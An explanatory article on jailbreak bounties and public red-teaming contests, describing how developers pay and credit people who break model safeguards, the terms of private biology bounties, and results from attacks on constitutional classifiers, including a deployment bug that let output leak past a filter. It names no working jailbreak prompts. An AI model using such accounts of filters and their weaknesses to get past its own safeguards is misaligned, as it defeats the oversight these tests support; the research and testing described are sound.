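# Jailbreak bounties and public red-teaming contests: how people who break AI safeguards are paid and credited

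## What jailbreak bounties and red-teaming contests are

A jailbreak bounty is an offer by an AI developer to pay outsiders who find a way past the safeguards on one of its models. In a public red-teaming contest, or arena, many people attack the same models on a shared platform for prizes and a place on a leaderboard. Both draw on computer security, where companies commonly pay outsiders for reports of software flaws, and both took roughly their present form in August and September 2024. The people who attack the models (breakers, for short) have varied backgrounds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists university professors, experienced contractors and "motivated newcomers" among those whom Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, admitted to its bounty.

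### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. For example, a chatbot trained this way will explain the properties of household chemicals but politely decline to explain how to acquire a restricted chemical. Sharma and colleagues use nearly the same example to illustrate which requests Anthropic's safeguards have to allow and which they have to block.

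A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it answers a forbidden request. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes the first chatbots as trivial to jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, points out that many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock only one specific behaviour.

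Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a given domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Each part of the definition corresponds to something an untrained person would need to make a weapon. The process has many steps, so this person would have many questions. They couldn't check whether the answers were right, so the method would have to work reliably. They would also need specific details, not just general knowledge. A universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards, while a trick that extracts one answer out of fifty would be of little help.

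The meaning of "universal jailbreak" is not quite settled. CNAS applies the term to a method that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. This is broader than the definition from Anthropic's researchers, which refers to a "specific domain." The difference can affect who gets paid, because a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks needs a rule for what counts as one.

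Refusal training is usually only the first layer of defense. Anthropic adds separate filters called constitutional classifiers. The company writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss, has a language model generate many example conversations that follow or break these rules, and trains the filters on them. One filter reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. A breaker has to get a harmful request past several systems at once, and much of the bounty money in this field has gone to people trying to do that.

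### Why developers pay outsiders

Red-teaming a system means attacking it with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weak points in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition as its starting point.

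Measuring the strength of a safeguard requires capable people to attack it, because its design does not show how long it will hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measures strength by how long attackers need to break the safeguard. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported from the institute's work that experts had broken every system they tested, but that the time varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. More capable models were not much harder to break. Capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will have a stronger safeguard.

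Developers do some of this testing with their own staff. But people who build a filter tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while building it, and colleagues who share assumptions are likely to miss the same things. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In an OpenAI white paper, Ahmad and colleagues report that DALL-E testers found a category of prompts that got past the defences against sexual images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of a later voice model found that it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, a problem nobody had been looking for. Ahmad and colleagues also favour outside testers because some risks take a chemist or a lawyer to judge, and because people outside the company have less of a conflict of interest. This is OpenAI's account of its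 own programme, so it is probably favourable, though the DALL-E example is concrete.

A handful of invited experts is a small sample of the people who will eventually use a model. Gray Swan (2024), the company behind the best-known arena, argued that professional red-teaming cannot predict what happens after a model's public release, and that an open crowd with an incentive to break the model provides a separate signal. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in such contests, but others without one also support the argument. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI both thought bounties for safeguard bypasses could help AI developers as vulnerability reports help ordinary software makers.

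### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Jailbreaks differ in some ways from ordinary software bugs, and for some years developers cited the differences as a reason not to pay for them. OpenAI's first bug bounty, which opened in April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for getting ChatGPT to misbehave. OpenAI's stated reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The same sentence appears in the programme's rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the bounty. People who find a jailbreak are given a link to a feedback form.

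In October 2023, Google based eligibility for AI bug rewards on who was harmed (Google, 2023). It would reward reports of hidden instructions that hijack an AI product and alter a victim's account, but not reports of users getting forbidden content out of a model in their own session, for example by jailbreaking it. Security teams see a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an attacker into something that belongs to someone else. A jailbreak breaches nobody's account, and any harm comes from what the user does with the answer. Google kept this position when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported, because it considered a reward programme not "the right format" for problems with content.

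Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce reliably. With most software flaws, the same steps produce the same failure, so an engineer can confirm a report in an afternoon. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A bounty programme therefore has to decide how often an attack must work to count. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March 2026 requires indirect prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to take over its behaviour) to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are outside that programme too, and OpenAI handles them in occasional private campaigns.

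Software security has an agreed scale for how severe a flaw is, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but jailbreaks have none. The draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 shows why one is hard to build. It scores a jailbreak largely by how far the output takes an attacker beyond tools already within reach, so the same finding can score lower as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, would have rated as serious. The same prompt and output score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

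Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. This fits an earlier conclusion by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly, and that they cost money or reduce performance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both work in AI safety research, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, since some methods let defenders block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. They dispute Google's claim that such fixes take long-term effort.

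The Fable 5 case partly supports both camps. Anthropic fixed the reported technique within weeks. But a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden from examples, and no set of examples can define that boundary for every case, so there will be another technique. Individual jailbreaks look fixable, with tradeoffs, but so far the underlying weakness does not. Anthropic's own severity draft allows for jailbreaks with no near-term mitigation.

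These issues affect credit as well as payment. OpenAI promises in its security rules to acknowledge the first researcher to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change. Each of these conditions assumes a discrete bug. If two people submit differently worded prompts that exploit the same weakness, it is unclear whether they have found one vulnerability or two. It is also unclear whose report caused the change if the developer then retrains a filter on thousands of examples. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on reporting AI security problems, lists vulnerability ownership among the unresolved questions for AI systems.

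### The first programmes

Companies were late to pay for jailbreaks, and their early AI bug bounty programmes excluded them. Bug bounties for AI products gained some official encouragement in July 2023, when leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House that included helping outsiders report vulnerabilities. Google's October 2023 rules followed from those commitments. A year after the White House meeting, developers still mostly left jailbreaks out of their bounties. Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic, told Axios that many bounties explicitly excluded them, and that the industry broadly accepted that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent.

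His remark accompanied the announcement of a programme that did include them. On 8 August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard system that it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only scheme for safety problems in its public models, run with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* therefore slightly overstated the case when it said that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The new programme targeted universal jailbreaks of the unreleased system. Anthropic would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions, and it would ignore one-off lapses that nobody could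 repeat. This partly answers OpenAI's objection, because a company can grade and pay for results on a fixed list of questions even though the wider problem is open-ended.

Gray Swan opened registration for its first contest on 27 August 2024 and began the contest on 7 September. Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024) promised $40,000 in prizes and 25 anonymous models from nine providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Gray Swan itself. Anyone could register and take part without needing to code. The organisers wanted to rank the models by how hard they were to break and, according to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, their notice on the forum LessWrong, "to recognize accomplished LLM red teamers". More than 600 people took part, and on 28 October Gray Swan turned the event into an ongoing platform.

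### Two kinds of programme, five kinds of reward

Most later programmes resemble one of these two. In a private bounty, a developer chooses who may take part, usually has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (a contract not to reveal specified information), gives them one system to attack, and itself judges whether they have succeeded. In an arena, nearly anyone can attack many models at once, and the standings are displayed. Breakers who do well in an arena are publicly recognised, though perhaps only under a screen name, while those who do well in a private bounty may be known only to the developer and the company that runs the programme for it.

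The rewards for breaking AI safeguards in a bounty or contest include money, a place on a leaderboard and a route to work. Announcements lead with the money. In Gray Swan's first contest, the ten people who broke the most models also received $1,000 each. A high rank can lead to work too, and Gray Swan's *Presenting the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (2024) offered winners priority consideration for jobs and internships.

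The other two are named acknowledgement and publication, which the programmes offer less readily. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's later classifiers, credits its robustness results to "the dedicated efforts of our red-teamers". It thanks four people by name for feedback and discussion, and names the two co-authors who did their own red-teaming, but mentions the outside breakers only as a group. Some may well have preferred that, but none of them can use the paper as evidence of what they did. Gray Swan undertook to publish the findings of its championship, which would record the results without making any breaker an author. OpenAI's security rules mention possible rewards for academic papers on model safety, "in some very limited cases".

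Publishable credit is recognition attached to a named person that others can read, check and cite, either as an acknowledgement by name or as a publication under one's own name. In most research, this credit is the usual reward and cash prizes are rare. Jailbreak programmes do almost the reverse, advertising cash at the top of the page and leaving credit to a contract, a leaderboard or the goodwill of whoever writes the acknowledgements. One reward can lead to another, as when a high rank leads to a job interview. The open question is how far rewards can substitute for each other, and above all whether money and rank can do for a breaker what a finding published under the breaker's own name would do.

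## How a private jailbreak bounty works, from application to payment

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a standing private bounty for universal jailbreaks, and both programmes now concentrate on biology. The developer picks the breakers, writes the test, marks the results and sets the payment. Breakers control little beyond what they try and when they submit it. Small differences between the two companies' rules could mean that the same jailbreak earns a large reward from one and nothing from the other.

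### A submission to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, sets out the current terms. Applicants open an account on HackerOne and fill in an application form. Anthropic reviews applications as they come in and sends accepted applicants an invitation through HackerOne. It publishes no selection criteria and mentions no way to contest a rejection. For an earlier round, Anthropic (2025) asked for experienced red-teamers or people with "demonstrated expertise" in finding jailbreaks. It said it kept that round invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions.

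This standard makes it hard for newcomers to get in, because they need a record of breaking models first. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a practice environment without sensitive material, where applicants could test their ideas and explain them to the developer.

Accepted breakers have to sign an NDA that lets them say little more than that they took part. Anthropic then gives them free access, only for authorised red-teaming, to a special copy of its most advanced public model, with the same classifiers that ordinary users face. The permission is probably as valuable as the free access, because a week of questions about pathogens on an ordinary account would look like the misuse that Anthropic is trying to catch. The copy also changes with Anthropic's releases, so breakers who find a method that works one month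 may be testing it against a different model and different classifiers the next.

The test is a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares only with participants. The breaker looks for one method that gets detailed answers across the set. A breaker with no training in biology can see whether the model has refused, but may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Once the model answers, such a breaker depends on Anthropic to judge how well the attack worked.

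Breakers can submit a report at any time. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rublic, then pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. A method that produces thin or partly wrong answers might still earn something, but breakers can't work out how much, because Anthropic publishes neither the rubric nor any figure below the maximum. It reserves the right to judge by its "sole criteria and discretion" and describes no appeal process. Anthropic (2024) promised participants in its first jailbreak bounty detailed instructions and feedback, and it repeated the promise in 2025. The current terms don't include this promise, though Anthropic may well give feedback in practice.

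Only Anthropic can check whether a jailbreak is novel, because breakers can't see one another's submissions. Someone whose report Anthropic rejects as a duplicate can't verify that decision. The jailbreak terms also have no equivalent to the duplicate rules in Anthropic's separate public bounty for security flaws. Under those rules, Anthropic pays only for the first report it receives, provided it can reproduce the flaw, and pays one bounty for several flaws with a single underlying cause.

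Anthropic's maximum reward has risen with each published round, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 in 2026, while the subject matter has narrowed. The 2024 bounty covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 round dropped cybersecurity, and the current standing programme is mainly about biological threats. In the first two rounds, participants attacked unreleased safeguards, so Anthropic could fix weaknesses before release. The current programme tests safeguards already in use, although Anthropic still runs occasional side programmes on classifiers it hopes to launch.

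The May 2025 round gave participants early access to new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and closed on 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, released that day with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI ran its biology bounty in separate rounds before making it permanent. The first round, described in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025 and tested ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for its user. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from its list of vetted biology red-teamers. Those it accepted signed an NDA and joined a dedicated bounty platform.

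The challenge had ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got all ten answered from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 in September, but also required the breaker to succeed "without prompting moderation". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five in April and limited the test to GPT-5.5 inside Codex Desktop, the company's coding application.

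The requirement for one prompt rules out a collection of attacks tailored to individual questions, which might otherwise look convincing. A single prompt that works on ten questions is much more likely to work on an eleventh than prompts tailored to each of the ten. In 2025 OpenAI still offered $10,000 to the first team to get the whole set answered with several prompts. It dropped that prize for GPT-5.5, so the same result could then earn only a discretionary award.

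A clean chat is a new conversation with no earlier messages, so a jailbreak that depends on previous exchanges with the model doesn't count. This condition makes results easier to confirm, because OpenAI's staff can enter the prompt in a new conversation themselves. But a person who wanted help with a weapon could talk to the model for as long as they liked, so a model that withstands every attempt in OpenAI's challenge could still be jailbroken through a longer conversation. Anthropic's published terms include no such restriction.

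OpenAI does not define "without prompting moderation", but the phrase most naturally means that the attack must not trigger the systems that check conversations for forbidden content. If so, a prompt that gets the model to answer but triggers a separate filter earns nothing, so the bounty tests all the safeguards together. The breaker may not be able to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. A blocked answer is an obvious failure, but a system that flags a conversation for later review might leave no visible sign. Anthropic lists testing its own monitoring among the aims of its bounty, but its published conditions for payment do not include escaping that monitoring.

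OpenAI's rules also made each round a race, because only the first breaker to succeed could claim the main prize, even if a second found a different and equally good prompt. Breakers couldn't judge how close their rivals were, since the NDA covered all findings and communications. Anthropic offers a reward for each novel jailbreak, so a second breaker can also be paid if Anthropic agrees that the two methods differ.

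On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher sum also applied to GPT-5.5, which stayed in scope until 27 July. OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis and now asks only for a name, an affiliation and experience. Past applicants do not have to apply again. OpenAI promises to tell its researchers about changes of scope, and still makes smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. In the announcement, OpenAI mentions a "predefined biosafety challenge" without giving the number of questions, and offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" without the word "first". A second successful breaker may therefore now be paid too, but OpenAI does not say so.

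Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and doubled the reward. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether this is a better deal for breakers, because they can't compare the two sets of questions, and five hard questions can be a tougher test than ten easier ones.

| Programme | Date | Target | Condition for the top reward | Top reward | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
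| Anthropic | August 2024 | Unreleased safeguard system | Universal jailbreak that answers a defined number of harmful questions | $15,000 | Invitation after application |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invitation after application; earlier participants included |
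| Anthropic | Standing; terms of March 2026 | Classifiers on its most advanced public model | Novel universal jailbreak with detailed, accurate answers to secret biological questions | $35,000 | Rolling applications, NDA |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | First to answer ten questions with one prompt from a clean chat | $25,000 | Vetted list or application, NDA |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | GPT-5 | As in July 2025, and without prompting moderation | $25,000 | Vetted list or application, NDA |
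| OpenAI | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | First to answer five questions with one prompt from a clean chat, without prompting moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | Vetted list or application, NDA |
| OpenAI | Standing since July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Rolling applications, NDA |

OpenAI and Anthropic would treat an imperfect jailbreak differently. Suppose a breaker finds a method that gets good answers to four out of five questions and a vague answer to the fifth. Under the GPT-5.5 rules, this method would miss the main prize, though OpenAI might pay something for a partial win. Anthropic's sliding scale sets a less clear target but seems to leave more room for such a result, as long as Anthropic accepts that the method is universal.

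### What falls outside the paid scope

Most jailbreaks earn nothing from either company, because they are too narrow or have nothing to do with biology. The narrowed scope also leaves out some serious harms. OpenAI's questions in 2025 covered biology and chemistry, but for the 2026 rounds it mentions only biology. Neither company now advertises a standing reward for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical weapons, although both keep the option of running special campaigns.

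Cybersecurity has a similar gap. Anthropic paid for cyber jailbreaks under its 2024 terms. In July 2026 it opened a separate HackerOne programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, but mentioned no reward in the announcement.

People outside the private programmes can still report what they find. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to an open form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and again mentions no payment. Anthropic also wants reports of jailbreaks that already circulate in public, and one stated aim of its private bounty is to give people a reason to submit them through a single legitimate channel. The bounty pays for novel jailbreaks, so it is unclear what someone would earn for reporting a method found on a forum.

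OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers problems such as hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans, but it excludes jailbreaks. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn of the technology site DIGIT. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks will meet that standard if fixing them means retraining a model or a filter, so OpenAI's old objection still applies under the new rules.

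Google still does not pay for jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its most important products, such as an attack that makes an AI system take harmful actions on a victim's behalf. The essay argues that Google and OpenAI should make an exception to their public rules and pay for jailbreaks that release dangerous information.

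Rewards for ordinary security flaws have meanwhile risen well above those for jailbreaks. OpenAI raised the payments in its security bounty on 2 November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses for good reports and for loyalty to the programme bring the maximum to about $172,000. That figure comes from a hypothetical example OpenAI used to illustrate the new rules, as Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out, and nobody had received such a sum.

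In another of OpenAI's examples, described by Clubic, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, bonuses included. That is slightly more than OpenAI would pay for a universal jailbreak that gets its newest model to answer the company's biological weapons questions. The prices may not reflect how much harm OpenAI expects from each, since an account takeover flaw usually has a clearer fix. Still, a skilled person choosing between the two kinds of work would find a higher maximum in the security bounty. They could also estimate a payment from its published ranges and worked examples, whereas the jailbreak bounty publishes only a maximum.

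### Who decides, and how a breaker could tell

Anthropic has the final say on every award. OpenAI's main prize requires a breaker to clear all the questions, but OpenAI decides whether an answer counts as successful and whether a jailbreak is a "true" universal one. It also has full discretion over awards for partial wins.

Neither company explains these clauses, but several reasons are easy to see. Publishing a full marking scheme for questions about biological weapons would be dangerous because it would describe what a good answer contains. A breaker who knew exactly how answers were scored might also aim for a high score instead of a method that works in general. And a developer can't list every kind of jailbreak in advance, so it needs some freedom to reward an unexpected one and to reject a result that technically meets the rules but reveals nothing harmful.

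Any bounty can also attract junk reports. Clubic reports that curl, an open-source software project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable submissions, some written with AI. Junk reports are a weaker argument for discretion in a private jailbreak bounty, where the developer has already screened everyone who can submit.

Together, these terms create a risk for the breaker. A breaker might spend weeks on a method, submit it, and hear that the answers were not detailed enough. The rubric is secret, so the breaker can't check the grade, and the NDA forbids showing the work to an independent biologist without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may use, keep and publish everything a participant submits, indefinitely and "without further obligation", whether or not it pays. A security researcher in the same position has more leverage, because Anthropic's security policy supports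 public disclosure of a flaw once the company has agreed to the timing. Other people can then eventually judge how serious the flaw was.

Honest disagreement over borderline cases seems more likely to be the main problem than outright cheating. A company that wrongly refused a reward would save at most $50,000 and might lose testers it had trouble finding. Both companies have kept the same testers from one round to the next, which gives them a reason to treat testers well. When a tester and the developer do disagree, though, the developer's decision always stands under these terms.

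Outsiders have little evidence on how the companies use their discretion, especially in the private biology bounties. Some figures are available for OpenAI's public safety bounty, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counts six rewarded reports, with an average payment of $250 over the latest three months. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so the count may cover a longer period than it seems to. By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The low count for the safety bounty could mean that OpenAI's systems are robust, which the essay considers most likely, that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI is reluctant to pay. Outsiders cannot tell which, because there is no published record of accepted and rejected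 reports.

Developers can tell breakers more about how submissions are judged while keeping the dangerous material secret. The essay suggests publishing examples of accepted and rejected submissions with the harmful details removed. Another approach is the one OpenAI takes in its security bounty. OpenAI has sole discretion over the final rating there too, but it starts from a public classification of flaws and promises a detailed explanation to anyone whose report it downgrades. Giving such explanations in the biology bounty would add little risk, because every recipient has already signed an NDA and seen the questions.

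Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks goes further. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise if the formula understates the danger but may not lower. A breaker could therefore estimate a minimum rating before submitting, which is impossible with the biology rubric.

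The draft would need changes before anyone used it to set payments. It gives a jailbreak the full score for availability if the method is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because criminals can't use a method they don't know about. But if rewards were based on it, a breaker who reported a jailbreak privately could get a lower rating than one who had posted the same method online.

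## What the bounties on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers found

Between 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a series of systems built on its constitutional classifiers. They found universal jailbreaks in some systems and none in others. Anthropic has cited the rounds in which none were found as evidence that its safeguards are strong, which raises the question of how much such a result can prove.

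### The prototype round

Anthropic's first bounty on the classifiers drew 800 applications. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen for their availability, experience and ethical judgement. They counted as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over about two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic scaled the payment for each report to the number of questions its method got Claude to answer.

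To grade the breakers' answers, the researchers first put the same questions to a version of Claude with no safeguards. A language model turned Claude's answers into a checklist of key details, and a second model scored each breaker's answers against it. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, breakers could submit a method, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

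None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that met that standard, though nine contained more than six. When Sharma and colleagues applied a stricter standard, requiring as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five qualifying answers, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 for these partial successes.

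One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a programming error, which let participants read up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the deployment rather than the classifier, and did not count it. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but the error would be just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which makes the company's case that its protections were good enough to release a more dangerous model, does treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

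Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this round is an estimate. The researchers divided the usage logs into time slices, counted those in which a person was active, and calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a paid survey. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the public figure is near the bottom of the range. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole range too high.

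The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and it presumably accounted for some of the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks.

### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a different system. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level, and received feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

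The participant count is probably too low. Anthropic's chart of the results shows 339 people passing the first question, and in the safeguards report it describes them as having got past the classifiers on that question. The count therefore seems to leave out anyone who tried the first question but never passed it.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced that someone had done so, after participants had spent a combined total of roughly 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (reported in The Decoder, 2025). In the end, four entries cleared every level, and Anthropic judged one of them universal. Anthropic's final message and hour totals are the same as Leike's, so they may slightly understate the work done by the end of the demo.

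Anthropic had announced two prizes two days into the demo, one of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and one of $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won the first prize, and Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the second as a team. Anthropic considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline universal, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. Tagliabue and the fourth winner, Andres Aldana, had each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic also paid Senft-Grupp and Aldana, although neither had qualified for an advertised prize, which brought the total to $55,000, and it published all five names.

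It is tempting to read the two rounds together and conclude that the prototype was stronger, since it survived and the demo system did not. But almost everything changed between them:

| | Prototype round | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited, 183 active | Open to the public |
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
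| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grader throughout |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, with payment for partial success | Prizes for clearing all eight levels |

The feedback probably mattered a lot. In the safeguards report, Anthropic says breakers needed at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question. Breakers in the prototype round got two attempts per report for most of the programme, so a method that needed 40 corrections would have been much harder to develop there. Anthropic also points out that a criminal would have no grader and would have to test the answers by following them.

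The filters differed too. Sharma and colleagues describe an improved set of classifiers for chemical weapons that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The demo also covered chemical weapons and probably used similar classifiers, although Anthropic did not publish the demo's refusal rate. A filter that refuses fewer harmless requests may be easier to break, but these two rounds can't show whether that made a difference.

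### From the May 2025 round to the next-generation classifiers

Anthropic announced no results when it closed its May 2025 round. In the safeguards report, published the same month, it says its bounty and other red-teaming had found several jailbreaks that drew out information about weapons. Most produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would, though this varied, and Anthropic says it had fixes for all of them.

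In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a more detailed comparison of four systems that breakers had attacked under the bounty. Each attack tried to get answers to eight questions. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and they recorded separately whether any attack got all eight answered.

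The first system, which Cunningham and colleagues call the last generation, kept the original pair of filters and protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The May 2025 round used the same model, so the figures may well include that round, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say so. Breakers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the system, four of which worked on all eight questions. The people who found those four reported taking an average of 27 hours.

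The second system replaced the separate prompt and answer filters with a single filter that reads the answer alongside the prompt. Breakers found two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. This system used about 50% more compute than the first, so the third screened every conversation with a filter that needs little compute and passed only suspicious ones to a better filter. Breakers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the third system, none of which worked on all eight questions.

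The fourth system, meant for everyday use, protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a detector that uses very little compute to monitor the model's internal activity as the model writes. Breakers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the 2024 prototype.

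| System | Model protected | Queries by breakers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, all eight questions answered | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.0187 |
| Single combined filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0051 |

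On these rates the production system is almost four times as robust as the last generation, but its rate is based on only one high-risk vulnerability, so it is very uncertain. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The production system is probably harder to break, but the bounty figures don't prove it.

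For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave breakers the old questions and marking schemes to practise on, and raised the maximum reward. These changes should have made the breakers more effective, which counts in the newer systems' favour.

No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

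### The thousand hours before Claude Fable 5

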